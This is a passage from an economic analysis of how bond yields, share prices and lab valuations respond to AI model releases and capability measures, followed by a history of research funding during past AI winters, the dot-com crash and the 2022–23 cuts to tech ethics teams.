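Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks could explain this, since some outsiders see models early. METR, for example, had access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. The early fall could also come from unrelated news, and Andrews and Farboodi have no direct evidence that bond traders knew what was coming.

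The periods around releases also overlap heavily. Thirty periods of 31 trading days add up to 930 days, more than the number of trading days between November 2022 and December 2025. In 2025, which had 16 of the 30 releases, a single day often belonged to several periods. Andrews and Farboodi separate the overlapping effects with a regression, but this works properly only if every release has the same effect on yields and the effects add up.

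Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, reduced the overlap by using only three days around each of 26 releases. Ten-year yields fell by an average of 1.3 basis points a day in those periods, or about four basis points per release, and rose by 0.2 a day at other times. The estimate is only marginally significant. It is reassuring that both short and long periods show a fall, since short ones miss leaks and long ones pick up more unrelated news.

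Christensen and Rudebusch studied why the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases, although a popular explanation for the rise is that investors expect AI to raise productivity. Either AI news did not cause the rise, or investors learned about AI mostly on other days, for example from company earnings or from seeing people use it.

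They also found that ten-year yields fell by about 1.0 basis point a day around Federal Reserve meetings, nearly as much as around AI releases, so falls on selected dates are not unique to AI. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi drew their comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases and Treasury auctions. The fall in long-maturity yields around good-news releases was still unusually large, and it remained after they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

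No single event explains the fall in bond yields around good-news releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had other reasons to buy Treasuries. But yields still fall when any one, two or three dates are left out, although the fall is sometimes not statistically significant. This also makes mistakes in a few dates matter less. For example, Christensen and Rudebusch moved the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, while Andrews and Farboodi still use the later date.

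These checks make coincidence less likely, but the two studies are not independent, because they examine the same bond market around mostly the same releases. Thirty events in three years is also a small sample for any method.

### Open and closed models

The choice of labs may matter more than the choice of dates. The four labs in the main study mostly release closed-weight models, which means they don't publish the numbers a model learns in training. By contrast, anyone can download, modify and run open-weight models, such as those from Meta, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral.

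Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared the releases of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than 15 days before it, relative to trend. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. When both kinds were combined, the effect was close to zero.

The gap between the two is statistically stronger than the rise after open releases, which is hard to distinguish from chance in some tests. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but Björkegren found no consistent difference when he sorted models by performance or compared Chinese open models with others.

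He also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's later result. Mixing open and closed models may have hidden a difference. Among closed releases alone, the estimated fall in yields was larger when the date moved closer, but the estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical support was weaker.

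### What bond investors might believe

The formula from Chow and colleagues implies that yields fall when investors expect slower growth or see less danger of extinction. In a simple version of this model, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered long-term real rates by 0.098 percentage points. They assume that σ is 0.5, so each point of expected growth moves the rate by two points. Expected consumption growth would then have fallen by 0.049 points per release, or 1.47 points over all 30, which is most of a 2% growth rate.

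If growth expectations did not change, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total. Unless other news repeatedly raised that estimate, it must have started at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least about 59% over 30 years. A chance that high would have added nearly three points to long-term real rates, which is hard to reconcile with how low those rates were in January 2023.

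Bond prices also provide a direct test of the second reading. If humanity dies out, ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries both become worthless, so a lower chance of extinction should raise both prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the only cause. Investors may also have expected less inflation, which would fit Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh's view that AI will hold prices down.

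Investors could also be optimistic about growth while safe bond yields stay low, for example if AI's gains go to people who don't set the price of those bonds. Suppose shareholders' income rises from $50 to $100 while everyone else's falls from $50 to $45. Total income rises to $145, but everyone else has more reason to save for a poorer future. If they buy most of the safe bonds, yields fall. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

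Different assumptions can reverse this result, however. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and interest rates rise in advance.

The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a more optimistic version, in which AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they save a larger share of their gains. The extra saving pushes yields down even if nobody expects their income to fall.

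*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues instead that growth makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending. The paper cites official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion of revenue, while mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion.

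They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. With either figure, expected growth would need to rise by only about 0.01 percentage points to explain the nine-basis-point fall they cite for ten-year Treasuries, a much smaller change in beliefs than the first two readings require. But this reading holds only if the windfall reaches bondholders, and Congress could spend it on tax cuts instead, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

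Andrews and Farboodi tested whether US debt had become safer by looking at credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Safer debt should have made insurance against a US default cheaper, but they found no clear change. This test is weaker than it looks, because research cited in *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) found that news of larger deficits raised Treasury yields without systematically affecting default swaps. Corporate bonds are stronger evidence against the fiscal explanation. If only government debt had become safer, corporate yields should have fallen less than Treasury yields around good-news releases, but they did not.

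None of these readings explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. One possible explanation is that the supposedly bad news was also good, just less so. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the supposedly bad ones. Almost all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, before forecasters became nearly certain, so it is weak evidence about later releases.

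Björkegren's contrast between closed and open models fits best with explanations based on who gains from AI. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones let many firms invest and borrow. The contrast is harder to reconcile with the fiscal explanation, unless open models add less to tax revenue. But the explanation based on who gains came after the result, and nobody has tested it on new releases.

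The bond evidence makes it more likely than not that investors outside the AI industry react to AI progress, so the belief that AI matters probably isn't confined to people who hope to resell AI shares. The evidence does not show that those shares are fairly priced. Yields could fall in the same way if investors expect AI to disappoint, expect a boom that leaves most people behind, or expect the government to collect more tax. Christensen and Rudebusch checked saving rates and forecasters' inflation expectations, and found no support for any of the explanations they considered.

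## Do share prices and company valuations follow AI capability?

People usually judge investors' views of AI by share prices, which react to AI news more visibly than bond prices do. Share prices depend on what AI models can do, but also on how much customers pay for them, how much of that money the company keeps as profit, and how much investors think the profit is worth. Capability, revenue, profit and share price can therefore move in different directions.

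### Why better AI can mean cheaper shares

Suppose a lab's models are worth $100 billion a year to their users, and the lab keeps 7% of that, or $7 billion, as profit. If investors require a 10% return and expect no growth, the lab is worth $70 billion. Its next models are worth $150 billion a year to users, but rivals have caught up, so the lab must cut prices and keeps only 4%, or $6 billion. The lab is now worth $60 billion. If interest rates also rise and investors require 12%, its value falls to $50 billion. Shareholders have then lost 29%, even though the models are worth 50% more to users.

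In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value American innovators kept between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above a normal return on investment. By his estimate, they kept about 7% at first, and this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. At that rate, they keep 2.3% after five years and 0.8% after ten. Over an innovation's whole life, they kept about 2.2%, and most of the rest went to customers.

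Nordhaus inferred the 2.2% from data on productivity and profits. It is an average for a whole economy, and some companies keep far more. Nvidia, with its 75% gross margin, appears to be one of them, at least while chips are scarce. But the estimate is a good reason not to assume that AI shares are cheap just because AI will be valuable. If AI were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, 2.2% of that would be $220 billion. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic alone would have to pay its owners about 40% of that amount in the first year to justify its first-day share price.

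Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how revenue can fail to follow capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's capability index. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers Fable 5.2 excellent for difficult tasks but not noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most others. The research firm SemiAnalysis says in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

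Anthropic also made the new model considerably cheaper than the previous one, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A lower price can still bring in more revenue if people use the model more. But OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between late September and late November, even though its models held or shared the top of Epoch's index for most of that time.

### A measure of capability

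The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models, or benchmarks, into one score per model. It began with nearly 40 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single benchmark is of limited use over several years, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. The index links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that took both. Ho and colleagues describe the basic method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

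expected result = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results at once.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Globaia, which charts the data, explains that only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

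The record score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to only 13 record-setting models. Extended to 12 November 2026, the trend gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164.5 and 174.1. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, beating the previous record by five points. That score was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the expected range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point".

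The scores are also imprecise. Epoch recalculates them as new results arrive, and its figure for GPT-6 Astra is 166 in one publication and 169 in another. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model had the best score in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Software is a large market for AI, so a lab could lead the index and still lose customers.

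### Anthropic's valuation and its models

The next table compares Anthropic's valuation with the index. The first three valuations come from its funding rounds, the fourth is the one Nan Ransohoff used to estimate future philanthropy, and the last is based on the closing price on its first day of trading. Each score is for the best model available at the time of the valuation.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Anthropic's best score | Best score of any lab |
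|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 141.8 | 142.7 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 144.4 | 150.0 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 155.0 | 156.2 |
| May 2026 | About $900 billion | 155.9 | 161.7 |
| 19 November 2026 | About $1.75 trillion | 174 | 174 |

Anthropic's valuation and its best score both rose throughout, but five rising numbers will correlate with almost anything else that rose over the same period. The two largest percentage increases in the valuation coincided with the two smallest increases in the score. The valuation tripled between March and September 2025 while the score rose by less than three points, and it more than doubled between February and May 2026 while the score rose by less than one. Investors may have known about stronger models that Epoch had not yet tested, which would explain part of the mismatch.

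Revenue matches valuation more closely than capability does. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and its valuation grew almost tenfold between September 2025 and its listing. The valuation was about 33 times annualised revenue at the start of that period and about 26 times at the end. This comparison uses only two dates, but it suggests that capability affected Anthropic's valuation mostly by bringing in customers.

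Private valuations change only when a company raises money or employees sell shares, so a lab whose prospects worsen can keep its old valuation for a while by delaying both. Public share prices change throughout the trading day, which makes them better for testing how investors respond to particular news.

### Five episodes

The trend column in this table comes from Epoch's trend line for reasoning models. Epoch fitted that line in September 2026, so investors could not see it at the time.

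| Episode | Price move | Record score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 27 January 2025 | Nvidia fell 17% in a day | 142.7 | 142.6 |
| GPT-5 and the MIT survey, August 2025 | The S&P 500 lost about $1 trillion | 150.0 | 150.5 |
| Citrini's scenario, February 2026 | IBM fell 13% in a day | 156.2 | 157.8 |
| Early October 2026 | Technology shares reached record highs | 166 or 169 | 166.6 |
| Anthropic's listing, 19–30 November 2026 | Its shares fell from $97 to $74, then rose to $106 | 174 | 168.5 |

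On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A month earlier, the company had reported that the final training run for the underlying model cost only about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, a record one-day loss for any company.

R1 scored 139.7, three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier, so it did not advance the frontier. The news was that a rival could come close to the best model at a low cost. Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose that day, so investors seem to have expected the benefits to move from suppliers to users, as in Nordhaus's estimate. The fear that labs would need fewer chips proved wrong, at least for the next two years. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was about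 three times its revenue in the quarter that ended just before its shares fell. R1 was already a week old when they fell, which is odd if investors were reacting to new information.

**GPT-5 and the MIT survey.** OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many users. Later that month, the MIT survey of companies' failed AI trials attracted wide attention, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a bubble. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell for five days in a row and lost $1 trillion (roughly 2% of its value). It rebounded the next day, when the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at an interest rate cut, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*.

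The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, blamed the fall mainly on GPT-5. The model's capabilities were close to the trend, but prices can fall despite steady progress if investors expected more, and Marcus said people had been sold GPT-5 as something close to human-level AI. However, the losses began eight days after its release. The MIT survey concerned whether companies earned money from AI. In *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, Kahn (2025) thought investors had reacted to a somewhat misleading headline about the survey. Kahn also saw their reaction as a sign of their mood, because the same news might have had no effect a few months earlier.

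In February 2026, investors began to worry that AI would work too well. The firm Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents replace office workers, company profits soar and consumers run out of money. Software companies' shares were already a third below their recent peak, and on 23 February IBM's fell 13%. But the S&P 500 stayed just below its record, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*.

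The best model at the time was slightly below trend, but better coding tools such as Claude Code, which the index measures only indirectly, had helped cause the worry. The Kent Clark Center asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar workers. With responses weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. The economist Anil Kashyap objected that large organisations could not change nearly as fast as the scenario assumed.

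In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and researchers leaving the labs issued warnings. If these events lowered share prices, they did not do so for long. *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) reports that by 7 October technology shares were at record highs, and gains for AI companies had outweighed falls in finance, health care and consumer businesses. Capability was on trend if GPT-6 Astra's score is taken as 166, or two months ahead if it is taken as 169.

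AI capability and share prices moved in opposite directions most clearly in November 2026. On 5 November, the evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Fable 5.2 set its record four days later. Yet American share indexes were at seven-month lows on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

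The reasons commentators gave had little to do with what models were capable of. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions trouble at Nvidia, worries about debt and the election of politicians who oppose data centres. Opposition to data centres may affect future progress, but it did not make existing models worse.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Five days later they were below $83. In *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, Dina (2026) reported that one analyst called this "the real price discovery", while three brokerages stayed positive. The shares later recovered from a low of $73.85 to close at $106.45 on 30 November, after rising 15.9% that day, according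 to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

The price rose 44% from its low within about a week, while Anthropic's best public model stayed the same. News about its rivals or customers may explain some of the movement. But Anthropic had sold only about 5% of the company, and the other owners usually cannot sell for some months after a listing. With so few shares available, a modest number of eager or nervous buyers can move the price a lot.

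### What event studies find

These episodes are a biased sample, because people remember them for their price moves. They cannot show how often share prices hardly changed when an important model came out. Andrews and Farboodi's event study of bond yields avoided this problem by starting from model releases instead of price moves. It found no clear reaction in share prices around the 30 release dates.

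This does not prove that investors ignore new models. If an AI company's shares typically move 3% a day, random movements over 31 trading days would add up to about 17%, and averaging 30 such periods would still leave an uncertainty of about 3%. An average effect of less than about 6% would therefore be hard to tell from chance, even if the periods did not overlap. Gains and losses may also cancel out, because a strong model from one lab is bad news for the others.

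*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the highest-ranked companies returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in the lowest-ranked. Investors apparently expected the highest-ranked companies to save on labour or sell more.

In February 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because they had come to fear that AI would replace the companies' products as well as some of their workers. A belief that AI is improving quickly can therefore raise a company's share price at one time and lower it at another, so outsiders can't infer from the direction of a price move whether expectations about capability have risen or fallen.

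### Spending on computing is not capability either

Because share prices are hard to interpret, analysts often use spending on data centres as a sign of progress, reasoning that more chips allow larger training runs, which produce better models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt this measure in December 2026, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the dominant source of recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the size of its training runs.

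A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $170 million, or 3% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The rest goes on experiments, unsuccessful runs, larger models and serving customers. The estimate assumes a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rented at $2.50 per chip per hour for about 29 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, but perhaps only 40% of that in practice.

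Algorithms can also improve much faster than the supply of chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that more efficient algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Together, these would multiply the useful computing available for training by almost 16 in a year. The extra chips would account for only about a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If chip purchases stopped and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, useful computing would still grow sixfold.

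That last assumption is generous, because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures cover only most of the year's Claude models, and one commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest, such as Fable, may have used more. Anthropic, which had listed its shares two weeks earlier, also benefits if investors believe it trains models more cheaply than its rivals. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish used the same figures to argue for a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

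Better algorithms give investors in a leading lab less protection from competitors than data centres do. A rival needs years and billions of dollars to match a data centre, but it can copy a published method in weeks, and employees who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. If algorithms matter more than chips, capability may spread faster, and the leading labs may keep less of the value it creates.

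Labs protect their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. Outside investors therefore have to value AI companies without some of the best evidence about how fast those companies are progressing.

### Which prices carry information

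Revenue is the most useful financial signal of progress, because customers pay for what models can do. But it lags progress by months and depends on price cuts, sales staff and how quickly companies reorganise. Rental prices for AI chips change faster, though a high price may reflect a shortage of chips as well as strong demand.

Differences between groups of shares are evidence of what investors believe about AI capability, though those beliefs may be wrong. When chipmakers' shares rise and software companies' shares fall in the same month, interest rates and general optimism are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they affect both groups. Investors probably expect AI to replace some software. Bond yields around model releases also seem informative, but economists do not yet agree on how to interpret them.

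The level of the whole market is a much weaker guide to AI capability. The market fell in August 2025 while capability was on trend, recovered in response to a hint about interest rates, and was at a seven-month low ten days after Fable 5.2 set its record. DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia mostly reflected competition and costs, and the swings in Anthropic's first fortnight were too fast to reflect the state of its technology.

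Share prices still affect AI progress, even when they measure it badly. A lab that sells shares at $74 instead of $106 must sell about 43% more of them to raise the same amount. A fall in prices can therefore reduce funding for AI research while models are improving faster than ever, and a rise can increase funding when they are not.

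## What happened to research when earlier booms ended?

Funding cuts have rarely ended a line of research. In earlier downturns, projects with a single funder suffered most, while others survived by finding a new funder or changing their name. Recovery took between a few months and about 25 years.

### The disputed AI winter of the 1970s

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Popular histories date the first one from 1974 to 1980 and often blame a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill.

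In the 1960s, Britain's Science Research Council helped set up a large AI department at the University of Edinburgh. By the early 1970s, the council was worried that British AI researchers were not delivering what they had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics.

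The council said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view, but *What is science for* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered the review at the start. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the review's purpose was to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The British cuts therefore came partly from a dispute about one group, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a whole field disappoints its funders.

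The cuts to British AI research were still serious. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* describes a "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, though it adds that work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983, when the government responded to a Japanese computing project with the £350 million Alvey programme. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but two academics who reviewed the field in Britain that year recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

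In the United States, the military research agency DARPA barely cut its funding for the leading AI centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). But it asked for more progress reports and more tangible results, partly because Congress had restricted military funding to research with a direct military use. DARPA also moved money out of robotics after an American panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built Shakey, an early mobile robot. Peter Hart, a researcher there, switched to another branch of AI when the robotics funding ran out, and later founded a company.

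Haigh doubts that there was a general winter. In 1973, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Membership is an imperfect measure, since a student can join without research money, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a collapse. Haigh suggests that the few elite laboratories hit hardest by the cuts also produced most of the people who later wrote the field's history.

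The 1970s cuts are a poor guide to the effects of a fall in AI shares, because AI had hardly any commercial products then and governments paid for most of the research. They are more useful as a warning about depending on one funder, as many safety organisations still do.

### The collapse of expert systems after 1987

The second AI winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold similar systems to other companies. Some sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language Lisp, which many AI researchers used.

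Governments added to the boom. In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a programme whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle. It spent more than $1 billion over ten years, according to War on the Rocks.

The products then disappointed their buyers. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that companies bought expert systems to save on experts but had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Few companies could afford that many, particularly because the boom had raised AI specialists' pay. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems also improved quickly and destroyed the market for Lisp machines. At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle.

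Federal funding did not fall straight away. The National Research Council's figures show that it was still growing in 1988.

| US federal AI funding, in millions of dollars | Basic research | Applied research, including Strategic Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 |

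Government money protected researchers for a year or two after the market began to decline, but not for the whole AI winter. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a less authoritative source, reports that DARPA cut its yearly budget for expert systems from $5.2 million to $3 million by 1989–90. DARPA redirected its computing research towards fast numerical calculation, for uses such as weather modelling, and by 1993 Strategic Computing had disappeared from its budget.

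Universities changed more slowly than companies. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that many established professors left the field. But grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt people at the start of their careers because there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

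The AAAI, the field's main American society, got through the AI winter partly on savings from the boom, when trade shows and magazine advertising had brought it a large income. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that after he became treasurer in 1986, he worked with the finance committee to hire professional managers to invest the savings.

### Which research survived the second winter

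Demand for AI as a separate product collapsed, but companies kept building much of the technology into other software under different names. They still used rules to automate decisions, for example, but called this "business logic". Rule-based programs also became central to network security. The United States granted about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules on patenting software explain part of the increase. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 expert systems were in use.

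The research that later mattered most had received little of the boom's money. A group at IBM was teaching computers to recognise speech by finding statistical patterns in large amounts of text, and did not call its work AI. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which update the probability of a belief as new evidence arrives. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had published an influential method for training neural networks in 1986, and Hinton continued this work in Toronto. Bell Labs developed a neural network that could read handwritten digits, and a manufacturer built it into cheque-reading machines in 1996.

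Haigh argues that the loss of faith in older methods made room for these ideas. That is plausible, but the revival of neural networks began before the crash, and their breakthrough in 2012 also depended on much faster chips and more data. Nobody knows whether neural networks would have developed sooner if the boom had lasted and some of its money had reached them. The history does show that research is more likely to survive if somebody wants it for a reason unrelated to the boom, as Bell Labs did.

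When the expert-systems boom ended, customers were abandoning the technology because it was expensive to maintain and failed outside narrow tasks. Today, by contrast, AI shares could fall even if the technology kept improving and customers kept paying for it. AI companies would then find it harder to raise money, but their revenue would still pay for some research.

### The dot-com crash

The dot-com crash is the closest of these cases to a general fall in AI shares, because it reduced the value of many technology companies at once. American venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003 and did not pass its 2000 level until 2018, even without adjusting for inflation. American telecoms companies cut their yearly capital spending by about half over the same three years.

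The networks that telecom companies had built became very cheap. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables around the world, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. Investors later agreed to buy 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, valuing it at about $407 million, or 2% of those assets. An owner that has paid so little can charge low prices and still make a profit. Cheap capacity like this helped later services such as online video, but it did not help the shareholders who had paid for the cables or the engineers who had lost their jobs.

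The crash also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the internet. Richard Townsend found that venture capital funds with large investments in information technology became more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as those in biotechnology. The funds had trouble raising new money, so some worthwhile companies probably failed because their investors had lost money elsewhere.

In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) studied whether downturns also change the kind of research that start-ups do. They compared patents from venture-backed companies with all other patents, in recessions and in normal times, using 2.68 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2017 and citations to them up to 2019. In recessions, the share of patents from venture-backed companies fell by 5.6%, even after accounting for the smaller amount of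 venture capital.

The quality of venture-backed patents fell too. The table shows how much more likely they were than other patents to rank in the top 1% on three measures. A patent counts as original if it draws on earlier patents from many fields, and as close to science if it cites a lot of academic research.

| Top 1% by | Normal times | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Citations from later patents | 2.5 times as likely | 2.0 times |
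| Originality | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Closeness to science | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

The whole decline came from early-stage companies. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while later-stage deals hardly changed.

Start-ups could become less innovative in a recession because they grow more cautious or because investors choose more cautious ones. The evidence favours the second explanation. Companies that filed patents both in a boom and in a recession did not become less innovative. Companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession also avoided most of the decline in quality, probably because they did not need new money so soon. Investors seem to save their cash for companies they have already backed and, when they back a new one, to prefer those that will soon be profitable. The theory of financing risk predicts this behaviour.

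The pandemic provided another test in early 2020, because it arrived too suddenly for the supply of good ideas to have changed. Early-stage deals in the United States fell from 114 a week to 75. Across 139 industries, the fall in early-stage deals had almost no correlation with the fall in share prices, although the two should have moved together if investors had simply been reacting to worse prospects. *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, a newer version of the study, finds that early-stage investments in start-up hubs drove the decline in the most innovative patents.

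The results may not fully apply to a crash in AI shares, because the study measures recessions. The American recession of 2001 lasted only from March to November, but venture funding kept falling until 2003. The study therefore counts much of the dot-com bust as normal times, which probably makes the estimated effect smaller. It also covers start-ups, not labs as large as OpenAI, and most independent safety research depends on grants instead of venture capital. Its clearest lesson for AI is that young companies with unusual ideas would probably lose funding first.

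### The cuts to ethics teams in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, interest rates rose and the pandemic-era growth in online business slowed. Technology companies that had hired quickly began laying off staff, and several closed or shrank the teams that studied the ethics of their products.

| Company | Cuts across the company | Cuts to ethics teams |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About half of 7,500 employees | Nearly all of its ethical AI team |
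| Meta, autumn 2022 | 11,000 jobs, or 13% | Closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | 10,000 jobs, or just under 5% | Closed its ethics and society team, which had seven people left |

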